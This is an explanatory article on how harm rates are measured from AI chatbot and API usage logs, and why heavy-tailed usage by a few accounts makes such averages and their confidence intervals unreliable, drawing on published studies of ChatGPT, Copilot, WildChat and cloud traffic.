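# Heavy-tailed usage and the noise in harm rates measured from AI usage logs

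## What is a harm rate measured from usage logs?

Companies that run AI chatbots keep usage logs, which are records of the conversations or requests their systems have handled. A harm rate is the share of conversations, responses or users in those logs that meet a written definition of harm or misuse. Developers measure harm rates to learn how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. They also cite them as evidence that a safety intervention has worked. A safety intervention is a change that should lower the rate, such as a new model, a filter, a round of account bans or a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every request).

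One such rate comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model GPT-5.2 Thinking gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide in 5.0 of every 100,000 assistant turns, or one in 20,000. An assistant turn is one reply by the model.

### From log to rate

The first step in measuring a harm rate is to select the part of the log that the analyst may use. Williams and colleagues kept only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, the enterprise product and conversations with file attachments. They also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model.

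The analyst draws a random sample from the eligible traffic. For GPT-5.2, the sample held about 200,000 conversations, the latest from the end of January 2026. A grader, either a person or a model, then decides whether each sampled conversation meets the definition of harm. For GPT-5.2, the grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which used a written prompt for each category of harm and judged only the final assistant turn. Graders make mistakes, and when a harm is rare, the mistakes can outnumber the real cases. The harm rate is K/N, where K is the number of items marked harmful and N is the number graded.

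With 200,000 graded turns, a rate of 5.0 per 100,000 means about ten failures. Williams and colleagues do not report the count, and it may be somewhat higher, because they also list a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for another harm and an earlier model. That sample was also about 200,000 conversations, in which a single event would give a rate of 0.5. Either way, the published figure is based on a small number of cases.

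The same pipeline can measure things other than harm. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations, took one message from each, and had language models sort the messages by topic without any human reading them. A harm rate differs mainly because almost every item is classified as harmless.

### Per response, per conversation or per user

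A harm rate depends on its denominator as much as on the count of harmful responses. Suppose two logs each cover four weeks and hold 10,000 responses, in 1,000 conversations, by 100 users who are all active every week. In each log, twenty responses are harmful, each in a different conversation. In log A, twenty different users received one harmful response each. In log B, a single user received all twenty, five a week.

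| Unit | Total in the log | Harmful in log A | Rate in log A | Harmful in log B | Rate in log B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 20 | 0.2% |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 20 | 2% |
| User-week (one user in one week) | 400 | 20 | 5% | 4 | 1% |
| User | 100 | 20 | 20% | 1 | 1% |

Log A alone gives three correct harm rates: 0.2% of responses, 2% of conversations and 20% of users. Log B has the same rates per response and per conversation, so someone who sees only those two rates can't tell the logs apart. But only one user in log B encountered the harm, perhaps by seeking it out.

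The right unit depends on the question. A rate per response describes how the model behaves each time it replies. A rate per user describes how many people the harm reaches, and it can rise over a longer period because each user has more chances to encounter the harm. A weekly user rate can't be converted into a monthly one without knowing whether the same people are affected each week. In log A, the average weekly rate is 5% and the four-week rate is 20%, while in log B both are 1%.

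Published figures differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are rates of distress among users, not of failure by the model. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users. At that volume, the psychosis and mania figures would mean roughly half a million people and 1.8 million messages a week, or about two to six messages per person after allowing for rounding.

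Unlike the two pairs above, OpenAI's figures on suicide differ in definition as well as unit, so their ratio has no clear meaning. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit *or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

Social media companies faced this problem earlier. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) at the image-sharing site Pinterest define prevalence as the share of views that went to content violating a policy, rather than the share of items that violate it. If one of ten images violates a policy and receives 910 of their 1,000 total views, the rate is 10% by items and 91% by views. They chose views because a single item can be seen by millions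 of people or by nobody.

The analyst also chooses a unit when drawing the sample. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. One weighted users by the number of messages they sent, so busy users dominate it. The other took at most six messages from each user. A harm that only busy users meet would look more common in the first sample than in the second.

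### Some statistical vocabulary

*Variance* measures how widely values scatter around their average. It is calculated as the average squared distance from that average. Five users who send 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 messages have an average of 10 and a variance of 2. Five users who send 1, 1, 1, 1 and 46 messages have the same average but a variance of 324.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, caused by chance in the sampling. Suppose an analyst grades a random sample of 10,000 conversations from a log in which 1% are harmful. Such samples contain 100 harmful conversations on average, but one may contain 92 and another 109. For a yes-or-no label with true rate p and a sample of n independent items, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. In this example, it is about 0.1 percentage points, or ten conversations.

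A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a measured rate of 1% with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points has an interval of 0.8% to 1.2%. If the analyst repeated the sampling many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate. Dobi and colleagues report intervals of this form with Pinterest's daily figures.

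A difference is *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, by convention. Suppose that another 10,000 conversations, from the following month, give a rate of 0.9% instead of 1%. The difference of 0.1 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.14, so it is not evidence of a change. A drop to 0.5% would be about four standard errors and therefore significant, though its cause would still be unknown.

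A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very large values are common enough that a few cases supply much of the total. Message counts can have a heavy tail, since one account in a thousand, perhaps run by a program rather than a person, may send as many messages as the other 999 together. Height does not, because the tallest of a thousand adults adds almost nothing to the group's combined height.

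Heavy tails matter here because the square-root formula, which Williams and colleagues use for the error bars on their rates, assumes that conversations are independent. All twenty harmful responses in log B reflect one person's habits, so the formula is a poor guide to what another hundred users would do.

### Level, forecast and effect

A statement such as "the self-harm rate was 5 per 100,000" can support three claims, and they do not carry the same uncertainty.

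The most modest claim is about the harm rate in this log over this period. The estimate can differ from the true rate only because of sampling error and grading errors, and grading every eligible conversation would remove the sampling error. For GPT-5.2's self-harm rate, the formula above with 200,000 turns gives a standard error of about 1.6 per 100,000, close to a third of the rate. The claim covers only eligible traffic, from which Williams and colleagues excluded enterprise customers and API clients.

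Forecasting the rate for a later period is harder, because even a complete count of January leaves February uncertain. People change how they use the system. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The user population changes too. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, 200 million more than two months before, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Williams and colleagues, who forecast a new model's rates by replaying old conversations through it, note that future traffic may also differ from past traffic because of world events, new tools and the seasons. If one user supplied half of last month's harmful conversations, the forecast depends largely on whether that user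 returns.

The effect of a safety intervention is the hardest of the three to estimate. It is the difference between the rate after the intervention and the rate the same period would have had without it. Nobody can observe that second rate, so developers often use an earlier rate instead. The difference then includes sampling error from both rates and the effect of anything else that changed between the two periods. If the developer of log B installs a new filter on the day the log's one troublesome user goes on holiday, the harm rate drops to zero, but it would have done so without the filter.

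In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses falling short of its desired behavior by 65% in challenging mental-health conversations "in recent production traffic", compared with the version of 15 August. The update accounts for the whole 65% only if the later conversations were about as difficult as the earlier ones and the responses were graded by the same standard. Both may well be true. OpenAI supported the estimate with clinicians' ratings of responses to challenging conversations, which favored the new model over the older GPT-4o. It gave sample sizes for those ratings but not for the production figure, and it warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones as its tools change. Two rates reported alone are even weaker evidence. GPT-5.4's self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is lower than GPT-5.2's 5.0,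 but the difference is less than one standard error of the GPT-5.2 figure.

### Billions of conversations, few events

Even on a service with a billion users, analysts grade only a sample of conversations, so they can't reliably detect harms that occur below a certain rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate this limit for a sample of 100,000 conversations. One observed event corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but the true rate has to be about 0.003% for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million has about a one-in-ten chance of including it.

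Grading everything would solve only part of this. A log of two billion conversations would contain about 200 failures of that kind. Suppose a single automated account produced 150 of them and fifty other users met one each. An analyst who graded every conversation without error would know the failure rate in the log exactly. But to forecast the rate or judge a new filter, the analyst would have only the behavior of those fifty-one users to go on, and three quarters of the rate would depend on what the automated account did next.

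## How unevenly are use and misuse spread across users?

In the invented log, one automated account produced three quarters of the failures, and real traffic can be just as lopsided. Companies that serve AI models study how much each user sends so they can plan computing capacity, and some have published good figures. Figures on who produces harmful conversations are much scarcer, and most concern something close to harm rather than harm itself.

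### API traffic

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.54 billion requests to twelve models on Alibaba's cloud service. It grouped the requests by client, which can be a single end user or an application such as another company's chatbot. Over 48 hours, 29 (1.2%) of the 2,412 clients using the cheapest general-purpose model sent 90% of its requests. Xiang and colleagues judged traffic to deepseek-r1, a reasoning model, to be less skewed, but 10 of its 25,913 clients still sent half of the requests.

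Many of the biggest clients are probably programs. One of the top clients of an Alibaba image model sent pictures of exactly the same size for 24 hours. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) saw similar signs in a complete request log from another hosting platform. The log, which they made public, holds 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026. When a user called the same model twice in a row, the second request came within a tenth of a second about half the time, faster than anyone types. Nixon and colleagues suggest the heaviest users may be automated applications, proxy services or routers (programs that pass each request to one of several models).

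Users in that log averaged about 19,400 requests each over the year, or about 370 a week, though most sent relatively few. The ChatGPT totals that Chatterji and colleagues gave for July 2025 work out to about 26 messages per user per week. Requests and messages aren't quite equivalent, since an AI agent can make dozens of requests to carry out one instruction, but the gap gives an idea of how different API traffic is from chat.

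Harm rates are harder to measure in API traffic because one client can represent many people. Suppose a companionship app with thousands of customers sends 5% of a model's requests. Those customers appear in the model developer's log as one client. If the app's system prompt is badly written, all of them may get harmful replies at once, and if a single customer is misusing the app, the log may not show which one.

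### Chatbot traffic

An account on a consumer chatbot usually belongs to one person, whose typing speed limits how much they can use it. Use is still very uneven. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) counted the days on which people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Most people used it on few days, and the counts had a heavy tail.

Conversations must be more concentrated among heavy users than active days are, because people who used Copilot on more days also held more conversations on each of them. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people active on up to 10 days and 8.9% among those active on 26 or more, while small talk made up 2.4% and 1.5%. Heavy users would therefore account for a larger share of harms that arise in coding than of harms that arise in small talk.

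Hicke and Tomlinson also studied WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of conversations from free chatbots whose users agreed to publication. WildChat has no accounts, so they treated each hashed internet address (a scrambled version that hides the original) as a user. They excluded addresses that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, and left 1,830,631 addresses with 2,522,330 conversations. The removed addresses were about 0.17% of the total but held 21% of the conversations, averaging 218 each, compared with 1.4 for the rest.

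Those figures may not reflect individual use, because the filter was meant to remove shared networks. An office or a university may put hundreds of people behind one address, in which case 218 conversations would not be unusual. The opposite error also occurs when someone who chats at home, in a café and at the library is counted as three light users.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) tried to correct the second error in an earlier release of WildChat by merging addresses in the same region that had sent very similar prompts. About a third of the 573,453 English conversations asked for fiction, and 2% of the users who asked for it produced more than 80% of those conversations. One user requested over 30 variations on a story about a time-traveling news editor. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to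 7.1%.

Activity is probably more concentrated among a few users in WildChat than on ordinary chatbots. WildChat required no login and lacked the rate limits of a normal ChatGPT account. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that its users most resembled Copilot's most active users, which limits how well it can stand in for private logs.

### Power laws, lognormals and cutoffs

Researchers often describe such lopsided volumes with a *power law*, in which the share of users whose volume exceeds x is proportional to x to the power −α, where α is the *tail exponent*. With α = 1.5, about one in 32 users who send more than 100 messages also sends more than 1,000, and about one in 32 of those sends more than 10,000. The ratio is the same for any tenfold increase in volume. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and with α = 1 the ratio is one in ten.

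A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the volume follows a bell curve, has a heavy tail that becomes gradually less heavy at higher volumes. Suppose the median user sends 10 messages and one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is a factor of ten. One in 7 of the users above 100 messages then exceeds 1,000, one in 17 of those exceeds 10,000, and one in 43 of those exceeds 100,000. A power law with an *exponential cutoff* follows an ordinary power law up to a certain volume and drops much faster beyond it. Hicke and Tomlinson reported this shape for days of activity on Copilot.

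If volumes follow a pure power law with α above 1, the busiest fraction p of users sends a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the traffic. The top 1% would send 10% of it with α = 2, 22% with α = 1.5 and 66% with α = 1.1. The formula also works backwards, which puts the published shares on one scale:

| Log | Busiest users | Their share | α that a pure power law would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's cheapest general model (Xiang and colleagues) | 1.2% of clients | 90% of requests | 1.02 |
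| deepseek-r1 on Alibaba (Xiang and colleagues) | 0.04% of clients | 50% of requests | 1.10 |
| Fiction in WildChat (Gupta and colleagues) | 2% of users | over 80% of conversations | under 1.06 |
| WildChat-4.8M (Hicke and Tomlinson) | 0.17% of addresses | 21% of conversations | 1.3 or less |

The last row gives an upper limit on α because the filter did not select purely by volume, so the busiest 0.17% of addresses must hold at least 21%. The table supports Xiang and colleagues' view that the deepseek-r1 log was the less skewed of the two from Alibaba. But each α comes from a single point on the curve, and the same calculation would produce an α even for a distribution that is nothing like a power law.

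### Testing for a power law

The traditional test for a power law is to plot the distribution on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that this test can easily mislead. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution (which has no heavy tail), and all three plots looked roughly straight. They proposed a three-step procedure instead.

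The analyst first fits the tail. Real data rarely follow a power law down to the smallest values, so the analyst chooses a minimum volume and ignores every user below it. Clauset and colleagues try many candidate minimums and keep the one where the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve is smallest. The estimate of α is the number of remaining users divided by the sum of ln(x/x_min) over those users, where x is a user's volume and x_min is the minimum. (Clauset and colleagues' exponent is larger by one, because they define it by the density at x rather than the share above x.) As an illustration, four users with 110, 150, 200 and 600 messages, and a minimum of 100, would give α = 1.3, though Clauset and colleagues advise caution with fewer than about 50 values.

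In the second step, the analyst tests whether the power law is a plausible fit. The analyst simulates a few thousand data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and counts how many lie further from their own best fit than the real data do from theirs. If 10% or fewer do, the analyst rejects the power law as implausible. In the third step, the analyst checks whether a lognormal, a power law with a cutoff or some other distribution makes the observed data more probable than the original power law does.

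Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the second step, but they found the power law fully convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick*. Even there they could not rule out a lognormal, which they could rule out only for the amounts of data that web requests returned. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, point out that the procedure can reject a power law even when the data come from a simulated one, and they propose a simpler way to choose the minimum.

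One of the 24 data sets, the number of calls that each of 51 million AT&T customers received in a single day, resembles a usage log. The average was under four calls, and the maximum was 375,746. The best-fitting power law started at 120 calls, so it described only the busiest 0.2% of customers, with α of about 1.1. Adding a cutoff clearly improved the fit.

Cutoffs in AI usage data may partly reflect how people measure and restrict use. Nobody can be active on more than 183 days between April and September, and a day with one message counts the same as a day with five hundred, so the count of active days has an upper limit however many messages people send. Rate limits have a similar effect. If a service allows 100 messages every three hours, no account can send more than 800 a day, and heavy users will cluster near that limit or open more accounts. Nixon and colleagues saw many users of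 one model become active in the same period, and suggested that somebody might be spreading traffic over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits.

The exact shape of the distribution matters little for describing an existing log. The measured shares are enough, or the effective number of users, which is the number of equally active users that would give the same concentration. The shape does matter for forecasts, because two curves that fit this month's users equally well can give very different probabilities that someone ten times busier than any of them signs up next month.

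### Is harm concentrated too?

If every conversation were equally likely to be harmful, harm would be as concentrated among users as traffic is. But users also differ in what they do with a model, which can make harm more or less concentrated than traffic.

The most detailed study of this from a developer looks at emotional cues, which may or may not accompany harm. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) was a project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, dependence on the model and the use of pet names. One analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Most of them triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than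 1% of their conversations, or never. The rates rose steeply in the top tenth of these users, and a few people exceeded 50%.

Each of those rates is a share of the person's own conversations, so differences in rate multiply differences in volume. Someone with 100 times the typical volume and 50 times the typical rate supplies 5,000 times the typical number of flagged conversations. Heavier users also seem to have higher rates. Heavy voice users triggered the classifiers more often than a random sample of voice users did, and they triggered the one for pet names more than twice as often. In a 28-day experiment with 981 participants, total time spent with ChatGPT predicted emotional use better than any other factor that Phang and colleagues found. This is a correlation, and people who want emotional conversations may simply spend more time with ChatGPT.

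Phang and colleagues warn that effects on such a small population may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages or samples. Suppose all users have the same number of conversations. If 0.1% of users show signs of dependence in half of their conversations, and everyone else shows them in 1%, the platform average is 1.05%. If the small group starts showing signs in every conversation, the average rises only to 1.10%.

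WildChat has something closer to a harm label, because an automated filter checks each turn for toxicity. In the English data that Gupta and colleagues used, 94,870 conversations have at least one flagged turn and so count as toxic, and 67,744 of those are fiction. People outside the busiest 2% of users wrote fewer than 39,100 fiction conversations, toxic or not. Even if all of those were toxic, the busiest 2% wrote at least 28,600 toxic ones. Gupta and colleagues estimate that there were about 10,000 users, so about 200 people produced at least 30% of all the toxic conversations in English. If their fiction was toxic as often as everyone else's, their share would be about 57%. Much of this fiction is probably erotica that the user asked for, though, which some definitions of harm would exclude.

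Social networks offer a looser comparison. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a network where AI agents post, ten accounts made 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious items. The account with the most such items (22,447) posted a great deal, and only 35% of its output was toxic. For two of the other accounts, the shares were 94% and 99%.

But the remaining accounts made almost 80% of the bad items on Moltbook, and the problem was more spread out on another network of AI agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that 9,813 agents there had posted something toxic at least once, and that most of the toxic content came from moderately toxic agents rather than a few extreme ones. It cites a similar finding about human users by Saveski and colleagues (2021). So even where a handful of people account for most of a chatbot's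 traffic, we can't assume that a handful account for most of the harm.

### Accounts and the people behind them

Threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have stopped, mostly count networks or campaigns rather than users, so they don't settle how unevenly misuse is spread across users. OpenAI (2025) said that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam run from "a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer", and a pro-Russian campaign in Africa run from a single account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also refers to a cluster of accounts, a term that doesn't specify how many accounts were involved.

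The number of conversations would not measure the damage either. OpenAI thinks the romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, and the single account behind the African campaign got its articles onto several news websites.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to train rival models on the answers of its Claude models, which Anthropic's terms forbid. About 24,000 fraudulent accounts made over 16 million exchanges, or some 670 each. Anthropic attributes all of them to three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, at an average of more than five million exchanges per company. The misuse was therefore spread over many accounts but concentrated in a few companies. If one of the companies decided to stop, that could remove millions of exchanges, compared with a few hundred from banning one account.

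No AI developer seems to publish how many harmful conversations each user has, although a little-noticed document may contain such a figure. The closest substitute is a pair of rates for the same problem, one for users and one for messages. OpenAI's estimates for possible psychosis or mania, for example, imply an average of two to six messages a week per affected person. That average would be the same whether everyone affected sent four such messages or most sent one and a few sent hundreds.

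## Why do a few heavy users make an average unreliable?

An average of four messages per person is much less reliable when a few people send most of the messages. If everyone sends about four, different samples of a thousand people will have nearly the same average. But if a few people send hundreds, the average depends on how many of them happen to be in the sample.

### The ordinary case

Suppose an analyst draws N users at random, counts each user's harmful conversations in a month, and averages the counts. Call the variance of these counts across all users σ². The variances of independent quantities add, so the total over N users has a variance of Nσ². Dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The standard error of the average is the square root of this, σ/√N, so halving it takes four times as many users.

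This rule holds only if users behave independently of one another and σ² is finite. σ² is the variance of the population the users are drawn from, so it can be infinite even though any actual list of numbers has a finite variance. If σ² is finite, the variance calculated from the sample settles down as the sample grows. If the population has a heavy enough tail, the calculated variance never settles, because however many users the analyst adds, it still jumps now and then when a new user is much busier than everyone before.

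The usual 95% interval also requires the variance to be finite. Under that condition, the central limit theorem implies that an average over many independent users approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. The multiplier of 1.96 standard errors comes from that curve.

### The effective number of users

A harm rate per conversation is an average of users' own harm rates, weighted by each user's share of the traffic. If users' rates vary independently around a common value with variance s², the variance of the overall rate is s² times the sum of the squared shares. With N equally active users, each share is 1/N, so the sum is also 1/N and the variance is the usual s²/N. Unequal shares make the sum, and therefore the variance, larger. The reciprocal of the sum is the effective number of users, which equals the square of the total volume divided by the sum of the users' squared volumes.

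Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated an industry is. It is lowest when all firms are the same size and reaches 1 when one firm makes all the sales (*Economic Networks*, a 2022 textbook). *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) uses the index to study why whole economies fluctuate. *Lecture 5*, a set of lecture notes on that paper, gives the example of a million equal-sized firms whose output varies independently by 10%. Their total output would vary by only 0.01%, but real economies vary by about 1%. For firms alone to produce that 1%, their effective number would have to be 100. Gabaix found that firm-specific ups and downs at the 100 largest American firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in output growth.

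The traffic on Alibaba's cheapest general-purpose model gives an even lower number. Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of its 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. If those 29 all sent the same number of requests, and the other 2,383 all sent the same smaller number, the squared shares of the 29 add up to 0.9²/29, or about 0.0279, and those of the rest add up to 0.1²/2,383, or about 0.000004. The reciprocal of the total is 35.8, so the 2,412 clients count as about 36. The error from differences between clients is about eight times what 2,412 equally active clients would give.

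That is the best case, because any inequality among the 29 lowers the effective number. If one of them sent 30% of all requests and the other 28 shared 60% equally, the effective number would be about 10. In the deepseek-r1 log, where 10 of 25,913 clients sent half of the requests, the effective number can't be more than 40. That log has over ten times as many clients as the other log, but almost all of them sent too few requests to raise the effective number much.

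Concentration doesn't always make an average this unreliable. In the public WildChat collection, 0.17% of the 1.8 million internet addresses held 21% of the conversations. Given those figures, the effective number of users could be as high as 68,000, which is a small fraction of the addresses but still a lot of users.

The effective number also matters only to the extent that users differ. If every conversation had the same independent chance of being harmful, regardless of the user, a million conversations from 29 clients would be as informative as a million from a million people. At the other extreme, a group of perfectly correlated observations counts as one (*Cluster-Robust Inference*, 2022). Business clients may be closer to that extreme than individuals are, because one system prompt can affect all of an application's conversations. When every conversation in a month is counted, the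 effective number matters only for applying the result to other months or other users.

### When volumes follow a power law

The effective number can be calculated directly for a fixed set of users, but how fast it grows as more users arrive depends on the tail of the usage distribution. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, in which the lightest user sends one message and the share of users who send more than x messages is x^(−α).

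The mean volume is the sum of the contributions from users at each volume. The density of users at volume x is proportional to x^(−α−1), so their contribution to the mean is proportional to x^(−α). These contributions have a finite sum only if α is above 1, in which case the mean is α/(α − 1). The variance depends on squared volumes, whose contributions are proportional to x^(1−α), so it is finite only if α is above 2. With α = 1.4, the mean is 3.5 messages but the variance is infinite.

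Among N users, the busiest typically sends about N^(1/α) messages, the level that one user in N exceeds. With α = 1.4, that is about 720 messages among 10,000 users and 19,300 among a million.

When α is between 1 and 2, the mean volume per user is finite, so the total volume grows in proportion to N. The sum of squared volumes grows faster, as N^(2/α), because a few of the busiest users dominate it. The effective number of users is the square of the total divided by this sum, so it grows only as N^(2 − 2/α). The error shrinks as one over the square root of the effective number, or N^(−(1 − 1/α)). "Error" here means the typical distance from the truth, since a standard error in the strict sense requires a finite variance.

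If the number of harmful conversations per user follows the power law, the error in its plain average also shrinks as N^(−(1 − 1/α)). The busiest user has about N^(1/α) harmful conversations, and the average divides that count by the number of users, N.

| α | Growth in effective number with 100 times the users | Users needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 times | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 22 times | 8 times as many |
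| 1.4 | 14 times | 11 times as many |
| 1.2 | 4.6 times | 64 times as many |
| 1.1 | 2.3 times | 2,048 times as many |

The last row uses the α at which a pure power law would match the deepseek-r1 log. A provider with such traffic could not realistically halve the error by adding clients.

Data on companies partly support this slow averaging. A large company is a collection of smaller businesses, so its growth should be steadier than a small company's. In *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024) found that the volatility of American companies' growth falls with size to the power −0.2, whereas equal-sized parts would give −0.5. The formula above gives −0.2 when α is 1.25. But Moran and colleagues found fewer extremely volatile companies than such a model predicts, so unequal parts may not be the whole explanation.

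### Why a sample can look more precise than it is

An analyst who knew that the error was large could at least report a wide interval. But the sample often gives no warning.

Suppose that one user in 10,000 has 1,000 harmful conversations a month, and that one in ten of the others has a single harmful conversation. The true average is 0.2 per user, and half of it comes from the heavy users. If an analyst samples 5,000 users, there is about a 61% chance that the sample contains no heavy user. In those samples, the estimate is about 0.1, half the true value, with a standard error of 0.004. The 95% interval is roughly 0.09 to 0.11, which is narrow enough to make the estimate look very reliable.

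If the sample includes one heavy user, the estimate is 0.3 and the standard error jumps to 0.2. The interval now contains the true value but is too wide to be much use. Over many samples the estimates are right on average, but the nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only about 39% of the time, because the samples without the heavy users have both the lowest estimates and the smallest standard errors.

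In *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016) found a similar problem with spending on the shopping site eBay. They studied 174 groups of between 1 million and 30 million users. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent over $2,000 a week, but they accounted for 20% of the spending. In two thirds of the groups, the tails they fitted had infinite variance. They then drew 100 samples of 50,000 observations from each of two groups that had more than ten million observations each, and compared the sample averages with the full averages. The usual standard errors were only about a third of the actual error.

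The bootstrap, a common alternative to the square-root formula, does not solve this. It estimates the error by drawing new samples from the original sample and measuring how much the average varies. But a resample can't contain a user the original sample missed, and if the variance is infinite, the result may depend mostly on how many times the largest user gets drawn.

Finite variance doesn't guarantee accurate confidence intervals either. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, simulated a Pareto distribution with α = 2.5. Nominal 95% intervals should miss the true mean in 5% of samples, but they missed it in 13.6% of samples of 50, 11.5% of samples of 100 and 7.9% of samples of 500. With a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution they missed it in slightly under 5% of samples, so much of the error comes from the Pareto's skew. Counts of harmful conversations per user are skewed too, because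 they can't fall below zero.

Müller found a similar problem with real incomes. He divided American mortgage applicants into 300 groups and repeatedly sampled 100 people from each. The error rate was below 10% in only about 40% of the groups. He also cites a 1956 proof by Bahadur and Savage that no sample, however large, allows reliable conclusions about a mean without some assumption about the tail. Without such an assumption, a usage sample of any size could be missing a user who is rare and active enough to shift the average.

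Analysts often calculate *clustered* standard errors when observations come in related groups. For a usage log, this means adding up each user's deviations from the average before squaring them, so that a thousand similar conversations from one person don't count as a thousand independent observations. This improves on treating conversations as independent, but it makes each user's total the unit of analysis, and those totals can have a heavy tail.

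Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, proved that the usual justification for clustered errors fails if group sizes follow a power law with an exponent below 2 and members of a group are positively correlated. In their simulations with 50 groups, tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 9.5% with an exponent of 4, 14.1% with an exponent of 2 and 27.2% with an exponent of 1. The 9.5% rate suggests that having only 50 groups, ten of which received the treatment, causes some of the excess false positives by itself. A variant that recalculates the estimate with each group left out in turn had a false positive rate of 10.6% in the worst case.

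A more basic problem is that analysts may be unable to estimate the noise when one user dominates. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) cites a proof by Kojevnikov and Song that analysts can't consistently estimate the variance if the sample contains just one large cluster. If one automated account sends half of the traffic, its behavior this month is a single observation, and there is no other account of that size to use in estimating how much that behavior could have varied.

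### What a cutoff restores

Real users can't send unlimited numbers of messages. Any maximum makes the variance finite, so the error eventually shrinks as 1/√N again, but only once the sample is large enough to contain users near the maximum.

A limit of 100 messages every three hours allows 24,000 in a 30-day month. If volumes follow a power law with α = 1.4 up to that point, about one user in 1.4 million would reach the limit. A sample of 10,000 users would almost certainly contain none of them, and its error would behave much as if there were no limit. A log of 100 million users would contain about 74, enough for the ordinary rule to work reasonably well. Even then, the log would have an effective number of around 850,000 equally active users, or one for about every 120 actual users, which is plenty for many purposes.

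The reliability of an average also depends on which quantity is averaged. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) examined stories posted on an online platform and found that the number of views followed a power law with α of about 1.5 over the whole observable range. For viewing time, favorites and shares, the local exponent was about 3 to 4 and rose to 6 or 7 further into the tail, which looks more like a lognormal. Two measures from the same platform can therefore fall on opposite sides of the α = 2 threshold.

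According to *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), that line is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough. The paper proposes measuring how fast averages become more precise at the sample sizes people use. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) defines such a measure, called kappa. Let M(n) be the average absolute deviation of a sum of n observations from its expected value. Then kappa is 2 − log(n/n₀) / log(M(n)/M(n₀)), where n₀ is a starting sample size. For a normal distribution, M grows as √n and kappa is 0. For a power law with α between 1 and 2, M eventually grows as n^(1/α), so kappa approaches 2 − α, or 0.6 when α is 1.4. If a distribution has a distant cutoff, kappa eventually falls to 0, but it can stay well above 0 for any sample the analyst can collect.

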